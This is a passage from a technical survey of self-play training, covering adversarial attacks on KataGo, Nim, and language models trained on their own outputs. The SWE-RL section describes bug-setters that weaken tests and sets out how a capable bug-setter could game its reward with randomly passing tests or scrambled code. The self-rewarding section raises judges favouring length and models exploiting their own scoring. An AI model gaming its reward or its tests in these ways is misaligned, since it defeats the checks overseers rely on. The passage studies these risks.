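Repeating the training against this protected version produced a new adversary that exploited a deeper weakness. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle. But for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

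| KataGo's search visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing rule, and the last two are for KataGo without it. The rule made little difference to this attack, since the adversary won 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

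These win rates set a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays black equally often, the value of the game is zero. An opponent that wins 95.7 percent of games then gains an average of 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.914 per game, which is close to the exploitability of 1 for a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary partly adapted to it. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to save a game. With 1,600 visits it chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But these games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against shallow search. Against the final adversary, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost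 with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

The adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts few such cycles among highly skilled players, but this one includes both a superhuman program and a beginner-level one.

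Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. A later, higher estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers that share to about 10 percent. An adversary with about half as much training already won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Access to KataGo's network made the weakness easier to find, but people can exploit it without that access. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games and learned to build the rings himself. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the same strategy against several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1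 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The general strategy therefore transfers better than the adversary's exact moves.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

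Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training and compared it with two others. By then the developer had added positions that online players had found, and the share of games starting from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits per move, each new KataGo soon won over 95 percent of games against the adversary it had trained against.

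The third defence changed the network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn to evaluate a group's safety from local patterns and fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it only on games it played against itself, and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

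They then trained adversaries against all three defences. Most of these started from earlier adversaries, and the last column of the table includes the compute used for that earlier training.

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
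| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these attacks capture a ring of stones. In the exception, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary take two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

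The arms race gave partial protection. Its last adversary was trained after the final defence, so its success is not surprising. The separately trained adversary is a better test of whether the defence generalises. That adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original version beat the defended one in 66 percent of ordinary games at 4,096 visits each.

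The transformer's adversary took a substantial amount of computation to train relative to the transformer itself. Most of that computation went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting the adversary took less than training the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network, although a much deeper transformer or some other design might still avoid it.

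### Whether self-play saw too few rings

One explanation is that large rings under attack seldom arose in KataGo's self-play. The network could then learn a shortcut, such as treating any large connected group as safe, that almost never failed in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training position in a million contains a ring that is about to die. If the network predicts a certain win (+1) and the result is a loss (−1), the squared error is 4, which adds 4/1,000,000 = 0.000004 to the average over all positions. If judging rings correctly made the network even slightly worse at ordinary positions, training would favour the shortcut. If one position in 1,250 contained such a ring, the mistake would add 0.0032 to the average, or 800 times as much.

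Self-play may also hide the mistake when a ring does appear. If both copies rate the ring as safe, the attacking copy has no reason to surround it. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm the rating, even though it survived partly because the opponent also rated it as safe. An occasional random move is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because capturing a ring takes a sequence of correct moves.

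Tseng and colleagues' work with a transformer made convolutional networks a less likely cause, and they describe self-play as "a likely remaining candidate". They suggest that playing only against an equal opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. They do not claim to have proved this, and they allow that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally.

In the first results from the added positions, a small number of games with rings was enough to make KataGo resistant to the original adversary, as one would expect if it had lacked examples. A lack of examples could also explain why several programs trained by self-play have the same weakness.

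But networks trained without self-play can have this weakness too. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The purely convolutional network lost 70.44 percent of its games, and the one that also had transformer layers lost 23.91 percent.

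This is evidence that self-play alone isn't to blame, but it doesn't count against the broader explanation, since dying rings may be rare in human games too. The difference between the two networks also shows that the training data isn't the whole cause. But the mixed network faced only the old adversary, so the result does not show how it would do against one trained to beat it.

The nine-round defence is the strongest objection to blaming KataGo's weakness on a lack of examples. By the end, KataGo had trained on a great many games against adversaries that built rings, yet it still lost when a new adversary changed the ring's size, its location or the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to people. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to defend against the attack, and that an amateur could stop every variant by capturing the inner group in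 time. A lack of examples explains why KataGo didn't know about rings at first, but not why it failed to learn the general rule after training on so many.

Each new variant may itself have been rare in training, but then the network's failure to generalise is part of the explanation. More varied training could still help. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles or the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, because either might discover such attacks during training. If either method produced a robust program with the same kind of network, that would be much better evidence that ordinary self-play caused the weakness.

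### The winning rule in Nim

In Nim, rare positions can't be the main problem, because the same rule decides every position. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To see who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. Here are heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
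| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move can win if any column has an odd number of 1s. Here the twos column does, and the only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with an even number of 1s in every column.

The opponent's next move changes one heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The first player can always make every column even again by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and changing that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost change turns a 1 into a 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. An empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making every column even takes the last counter.

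The nim-sum is a number with a 1 for each column with an odd count and a 0 for each column with an even count. It is 010 for heaps of 3, 4 and 5. The rule therefore depends on parity, which is whether a count is odd or even.

### Why more games don't teach it

Zhou and Riis (*Impartial Games*, 2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and tested how often its value network could tell winning positions from losing ones. The last column of the table follows from the rule of the game, with every position counted equally.

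| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Only a tenth of the five-heap positions are losing, so a network that predicted a win for every position would also score 90 percent. The five-heap result is therefore weak evidence that the value network had learned the rule, although Zhou and Riis treat 50 percent as the level of random guessing. The policy network's moves are better evidence. With five heaps, its top-ranked move was correct much more often than a random one, but with seven it was hardly better than random.

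The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose on all three boards, although with seven heaps it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. As with the grid-painting agents, self-play results were a poor measure of how well the program had learned the game.

Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge of a position helps so little. Suppose every heap in a game of Nim holds at most one counter. The player to move wins if the number of counters is odd, so someone who can see all the heaps but one has no idea who is winning. In Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead. A weighted sum of the separate Nim heaps predicts the winner no better than guessing, so a learner has no easy starting point like the one in backgammon.

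Self-play also produces many wrong labels. The program labels each position with the winner of the game, but when neither copy can judge positions, the player who should have won often loses. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can make a network's parity predictions no better than guessing. Playing more games between the same players doesn't lower the share of wrong labels. It can help the program memorise individual positions, but what it learns about one position is little help in judging others. Memorising also soon becomes impractical, because adding an eighth heap multiplies the number of positions by 16.

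### Winning from the start and playing every position well

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position that can arise. Suppose a Nim board has one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. A player who removes the heap of 2 leaves an even number of single counters and wins whatever happens next. A program can become a champion on this board by memorising that move, without being able to tell whether 57 remaining counters are good or bad for it. KataGo isn't a champion in this sense, because the adversary beats it from an empty board.

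Chess programs can have similar gaps. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a pawn position built to work like a small game of Nim. The policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning move 20.7 percent. The value network rated the winning move highly, so a brief search corrected the choice. But in a game against the engine Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves and still couldn't find it after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that traditional chess engines would typically find such a mate almost at once.

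A neural network can compute the rule for Nim, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) describes a network that reads the heaps one at a time and keeps a running nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the total goes from 000 to 011, then 111, then 010. Another design also receives the previous position. If that position had a nim-sum of zero, comparing it with the current one shows what the next move has to cancel.

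*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* distinguishes what these designs can compute from what a program would learn through self-play. It credits the idea of reading heaps one at a time to the researcher John Schulman, who reported preliminary experiments in which a network learned nim-sums from correct answers. In self-play, a program learns only from the results of its own games, without being given correct answers.

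## Language models trained against their own answers, 2023 to 2026

To train a language model on its own answers, researchers first have to decide what counts as winning. In Nim, the player who takes the last counter wins, so every game has a clear result even if the program misjudges every position. Writing a letter or explaining a tax rule produces no such result.

### Preferring the dataset's answer

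Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, added a second stage called SPIN. In each round, the latest model answers the same prompts again. Training then produces a new model that prefers the dataset's answers to those of its predecessor. SPIN minimises:

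L = E[ ℓ( λ log(p(y|x)/pₜ(y|x)) − λ log(p(y′|x)/pₜ(y′|x)) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the dataset's answer and y′ is the answer from the previous model, pₜ. p is the model in training, and p(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. E is the average over prompts and answers. The constant λ limits how far the new model moves from the old one, and ℓ(s) = log(1 + e⁻ˢ) is a penalty that shrinks as s grows.

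At the start of a round, p equals pₜ, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If λ is 1 and the new model doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′, the loss for that pair falls to log 1.25, or 0.22.

Training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. y and y′ are then interchangeable, so any change to the model affects both logarithms equally on average, and the bracket averages zero. Because ℓ curves upwards, the average loss can't be lower than ℓ(0), which is log 2, and the unchanged model already achieves this. If the distributions differ, some answers are more common in the dataset than in the model's output, and with a suitable λ the model can lower the loss by making them more probable.

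Chen and colleagues also derive the result of an ideal round:

pₜ₊₁(y|x) is proportional to pₜ(y|x) × (p_data(y|x)/pₜ(y|x))^(1/λ)

Suppose the dataset gives answer A to a question 80 percent of the time and B otherwise, while the model initially gives each answer half the time. With λ = 2, the model's probability of A rises to 67, 74 and 77 percent over three rounds, toward 80.

"Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models" (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model against its own answers, using a dataset it had already learned from. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with the largest gains in mathematics and in avoiding common falsehoods. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and by the last round the gains had almost disappeared. Further supervised fine-tuning improved the average by no more than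 1 percent, so the model learned more from the dataset through self-play than through repetition.

### A bias in the answers becomes part of the target

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation learning, in which one player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other learns to earn that reward. SPIN uses one language model for both roles. With the penalty ℓ above, it minimises the KL divergence between the model's distribution of answers and that of whoever wrote the dataset.

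SPIN therefore copies the dataset's errors along with everything else, because its update rule does not account for the quality of an answer. If answer A in the example is false, a model that initially gave it 10 percent of the time would give it 40 percent of the time after one round and 62 percent after two. Li and colleagues also note that a dataset's answer may be no better than the model's own, or partly worse, which makes the training signal misleading.

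Training answers can also depend on knowledge that their writers had and the model lacks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how people in Southampton commute. The original model gave exact percentages, which it had probably made up. The dataset's answer included an admission that its writer had no current data, and after one round of SPIN the model left the percentages out. But if the writer had looked up real figures, the same training would have favoured answers with figures, and a model without access to them would have had to invent some. As in the prize-and-frog example, the model would have copied a choice without the knowledge behind it.

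Chen and colleagues describe the answers their model was trained to match as human, but the dialogues in their dataset came from OpenAI's models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger model, so the result is weaker evidence that a model can improve without one.

Li and colleagues propose a version of SPIN with a bounded reward, so that no single comparison can pull the model too far. They compared it with SPIN and supervised fine-tuning on three models. Averaging the four benchmarks in their main comparison gives:

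| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| Bounded version, three rounds | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

SPIN barely outperforms supervised fine-tuning on these benchmarks, but they leave out the two on which Chen and colleagues reported the largest gains. The bounded version does somewhat better and trains more steadily, but it is still trained to match the dataset. Its convergence guarantee, like that of fictitious play, applies to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas developers use the last one.

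### A model that marks its own answers

SPIN can't take a model beyond its dataset, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a ceiling. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove it by letting the model judge its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. They kept a scoring example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had. Each later round had four steps:

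1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, three times over, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and the next model learns to prefer the higher-scoring one.

The table gives the model's results after initial training and after each of the two later rounds. GPT-4 judged the contests in the first row. The last two rows come from tests with known answers, one of math word problems and one of factual questions.

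| Measure | Initial model | After one round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The model's judgement improved slightly although it received no further examples of scoring. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it became better at following instructions in general, including those for scoring. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. The later models won more often against a model trained only on the human-written answers.

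But average answer length more than doubled, and Yuan and colleagues point out that judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. If the training judge and GPT-4 share this preference, the win rate would rise even if the answers were no better. People may prefer longer answers too, so the human comparison doesn't rule this out. The scores for mathematics and facts, which don't depend on a judge's preferences, fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues consider most such scores roughly unchanged and note that their training prompts had little to do with these tests.

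A learned judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its instructions. When Yuan and colleagues described the five-point scale as quality levels instead of points to add up, one model's agreement with people fell from 65.1 to 26.6 percent.

### Whether a judge's errors compound

An error in judging can affect the next model's answers and also its scoring, since the same network does both. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* shows how this could go wrong in a simplified setting. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If each update matches these rewards exactly, the odds between two answers are squared every round:

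| Right answer's probability at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The same rule makes a model nearly certain of whichever answer starts with a small lead, whether that answer is right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues' method does not necessarily do this, because a model that writes out a score can rate another answer above its own first choice.

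There is little direct evidence about compounding. Yuan and colleagues trained only three successive models and did not study whether a model could learn to exploit its own scoring. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models that revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and flawed reflection can reinforce false beliefs. This concerns self-correction in general, so it is only indirect evidence of compounding in self-rewarding training.

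Later papers try to make the judge more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. It also describes earlier work in which a model evaluates its own judgements. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead tries to make a model's internal reward signals agree, which can expose random errors but not a preference that all the signals share.

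### Refitting a model to its own samples

Without a judge or a dataset to compare against, a model can only learn to reproduce its own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, where each generation of a model learns from data the previous one produced. Rare features of the original data disappear over the generations, a failure known as model collapse.

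The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance, a measure of spread. A program draws n samples from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws n samples from that, and so on. The usual fit, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. That mean lies at the centre of the samples, so they are slightly closer to it than to the true mean. On average, each fit therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/n. After k rounds the expected variance is:

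σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, each round loses 1 percent, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so about 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Correcting the bias in the variance estimate doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant, and prove that the variance still goes to zero. For example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average stays the same, but one increase and one decrease together leave 75 percent of the original variance. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others.

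The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, n. Suresh and colleagues find similarly that a word occurring m times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/k). For ten rounds, this minimum is 63 percent for a word that occurred 10 times and over 99.99 percent for one that occurred 100 times. Once a word's count reaches zero, it never returns, just as retraining on won games can't recover a move that has a probability of zero.

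### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each generation discards the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add the generated data to it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact limit for the Gaussian case. If the n original samples stay in the training set, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of its true value, however much generated data is added. With n = 100, at least 98 percent remains, compared with 37 percent after 100 rounds of replacement.

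Larger batches can also preserve the variance. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that a program that refits only to its newest samples avoids this form of collapse if the batch size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. For example, with batches of 100, 400, 900 and so on, the maximum-likelihood fit loses less than 2 percent of the variance in total.

Preserving the spread doesn't make the estimate correct, because the mean of the original 100 samples differs from the true mean by chance, and generated samples contain no information that could correct it. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimates approach the truth only if enough fresh real data keeps arriving. Any fixed share of real samples in each new batch is enough, even when the program can't tell them from generated ones. The share may also shrink over time, but with batches of constant size, a share of 1/t in round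 t shrinks too quickly. Even with a fixed share, convergence can be very slow when most of each batch is generated.

Collecting more real data from the same source doesn't remove a systematic bias, because the new samples have the same bias. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes growing error from the amplification of artefacts, which are flaws that earlier models introduced. Its result on accumulated data concerns growing error.

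### When a model's guesses return as examples

In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask when a generator can still succeed if its own outputs are mixed into its data. In their game, an adversary secretly picks a language, an infinite set of strings, and shows the generator one example at a time. The generator responds to each example with a string and must eventually produce only new strings from the language. With replay, the adversary may also show any of the generator's earlier outputs, including wrong ones.

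Suppose that integers stand in for strings, and that the language is either all the positive integers or all the integers up to 3. The generator is given 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 4, and the next example is 4. A real example would confirm that 4 is in the language, but this one might be only a replay of the generator's own output. A generator that treats it as confirmation makes the same mistake as an agent with an auto-suggestive delusion.

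Whether replay makes the task impossible depends on the guarantee required:

- If a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, replay does no harm. The generator repeats the first example until it has seen that many different strings, so a replay can't mislead it.
- If the number may depend on the language, replay can make success impossible. Racca and colleagues prove this by extending the integer example to infinitely many languages, with 1 to n in place of 1 to 3.
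- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, and every string in the language appears at some point, it can still succeed whenever the possible languages can be put in a numbered list. For some larger collections, a single replayed example is enough to make it fail.

The method for numbered lists avoids producing strings that would distinguish the remaining candidate languages. If one of those strings later appears, it can't be a replay, so the generator can rely on it. Racca and colleagues compare their methods to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. These results concern what is possible in principle against an adversary. They don't predict how much generated text on the web would harm a real language model.

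### What decides which answer gains

Like game self-play, all these methods train a model on its own outputs. In SPIN this has a similar benefit, because training concentrates on errors the model currently makes. The difference lies in what makes an output more or less probable. Each ideal update multiplies the old probability of an answer or action by some factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

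| Training | Factor | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on won games | How often the action wins | The rules of the game and later play |
| SPIN | (p_data/pₜ)^(1/λ) | The dataset |
| Self-reward by log-probability | pₜ | The model's existing preferences |
| Refitting to its own samples | 1 on average | Chance |

A self-rewarding model's scores can agree perfectly with its answers even when both are wrong. Samuel guarded against this risk in his checkers program. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to train the first judge, but nothing outside the model checked the scores it gave in later rounds.

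Improvement also means something different in each method. In Go, a stronger copy is a harder opponent, but the rules for winning stay the same. SPIN's standard is also fixed, but a model that matches the dataset has nothing left to learn from it. Self-rewarding training has no such ceiling, but the model judges its own answers, so the standard changes as the model does, and a higher score may mean a better answer or a more lenient judge.

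## Language models that set their own tasks, 2025 to 2026

Computer programs provide the fixed standard that self-rewarding training lacks, because anyone can run a program and see what it returns. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on exercises it writes itself. The model sets tasks as the proposer and answers them as the solver. A verifier, here the Python interpreter, checks both the tasks and the answers.

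### How Absolute Zero works

Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program returns. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 1 returns 7 for an input of 3. The type of exercise depends on which part is hidden.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
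- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The verifier also tests that program on inputs the solver hasn't seen.

Training starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Each round then has five steps:

1. The proposer looks at some of its earlier tasks and writes new ones. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input, but not the output.
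2. The interpreter runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes, uses certain unsafe packages or returns two different outputs. The output of an accepted program becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts each task several times, which gives a success rate s.
4. The solver earns 1 for a right answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one. The proposer earns nothing for a task with s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s for any other.
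5. Both rewards update the same network.

With eight attempts per task, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty.

Some roles and task types earn reward more easily than others, so before the update the program subtracts the average reward for the same role and task type and divides by the standard deviation. A proposed abduction task counts as good only if it earned more than the average proposed abduction task.

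The proposer never supplies the answer, so its mistakes about what a program does cannot become labels. AlphaGo Zero had the same protection because the rules of Go determined who won each game. Running each program twice to see whether the outputs match is a weaker safeguard, since a program that returns the result of a coin toss passes half the time.

The table gives the average of the coding and mathematics scores before and after training.

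| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7B coder model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier 7B model trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had trained only on code. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Training the proposer had a small effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver of the ordinary 7B model, its average fell by 1.4 points.

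### Majority votes, games and software tests

A code interpreter cannot check the answers to most questions. R-Zero, a 2025 method described in detail in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's own most common answer as the label instead. It trains two copies of a model in turn. One copy writes questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question several times. If the solver's most common answer makes up a share s of its attempts, the question-writer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half the attempts give the most common answer.

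If the most common answer is wrong, training makes that error more common, as it does when a model is rewarded according to the log-probability it assigns to its own answers. The question-writer can also be rewarded for a vague question as if it were a hard one, because both can lead to different answers.

SPIRAL, also from 2025, has a model play zero-sum games against itself, so the rules determine who wins. Li and colleagues compared the three methods on one starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The overall score averages the mathematics score with scores on three general tests, including MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

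| Training | Source of feedback | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.6 | 37.4 | 27.1 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.4 | 52.6 | 33.6 |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the games | 47.0 | 53.2 | 34.2 |
| R-Zero | Majority answers | 49.1 | 51.5 | 34.6 |

R-Zero leads in mathematics, the subject of its training questions. The overall scores differ by only one point, so the choice of feedback made little difference over this short training period.

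*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real software. A 32-billion-parameter model from Meta both plants and fixes bugs. To plant a bug, the model takes a software project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks something. It then deletes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change, that some fail after it, and that each changed file contributes to the failure.

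The bug-fixer receives the broken project and the changes that would restore the tests. Its reward is +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt. Before the bug-fixer starts, the program deletes the project's version history, which could reveal the original code.

The trained model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified than the starting model did, and 7.8 points more of those in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written or human-selected problem descriptions and tests. This comparison is fairly strong because both models had the same starting point and training settings. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is somewhat uncertain because Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error there at about 2 points.

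### A task-setter that can always win

Wei and colleagues also explain how a sufficiently capable bug-setter could halt learning. Unlike a Go player, who cannot change the rules, a bug-setter writes both the problem and the tests that decide whether it has been solved. This gives the bug-setter ways to earn a high reward whatever the solver does.

Their bug-setter loses 1 for an invalid bug and 0.8 for a valid one that the solver fixes in none or all of eight attempts. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward for a valid bug is:

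R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term penalizes the chance that all eight attempts fail. The reward is highest at p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26, which Wei and colleagues round to "around 0.2".

The bug-setter could reach this target by writing a test that passes at random 26 percent of the time. Improving the solver would not change its success rate, so the solver would learn nothing while the bug-setter received the maximum reward. Requiring tests to give consistent results would not prevent this, because the test could compute a pseudo-random verdict from the text of the repair. The same repair would then always get the same verdict, but different repairs would get unrelated ones. The test could also include an exception that lets the original code pass.

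If designers took away control of the tests, the bug-setter could put a random fault in the code and scramble the whole project so that nobody could find the fault. Wei and colleagues call such strategies dominant, meaning best whatever the other player does. They concede that scrambling isn't strictly dominant, since the solver could make the code worse, though the solver has no reason to do so.

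A task-setter with less freedom could still narrow the training to one kind of problem. For example, it could set only multiplication problems and keep making them longer. Whenever the solver mastered one length, a slightly longer problem would bring its success rate back to the target.

This argument is theoretical, and the actual bug-setting models were far less strategic. When simply asked for a bug, they tended to make trivial one-line changes. Including the solver's success rate in their reward hardly improved results, which suggests they had learned little about targeting a particular difficulty.

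Wei and colleagues conclude that designers should limit this kind of self-play instead of running it until it finds the best strategy. They recommend basing problems on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions. They advise against using self-play to improve natural language unless training on human language continues, because agents can drift into private codes, as the negotiating agents did.

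### Which part of the loop prevents collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what keeps self-play training stable by varying the task filter and the rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what Python programs print. The filter admits a task to the training data only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. When the filter is off, every task in a readable format is admitted.

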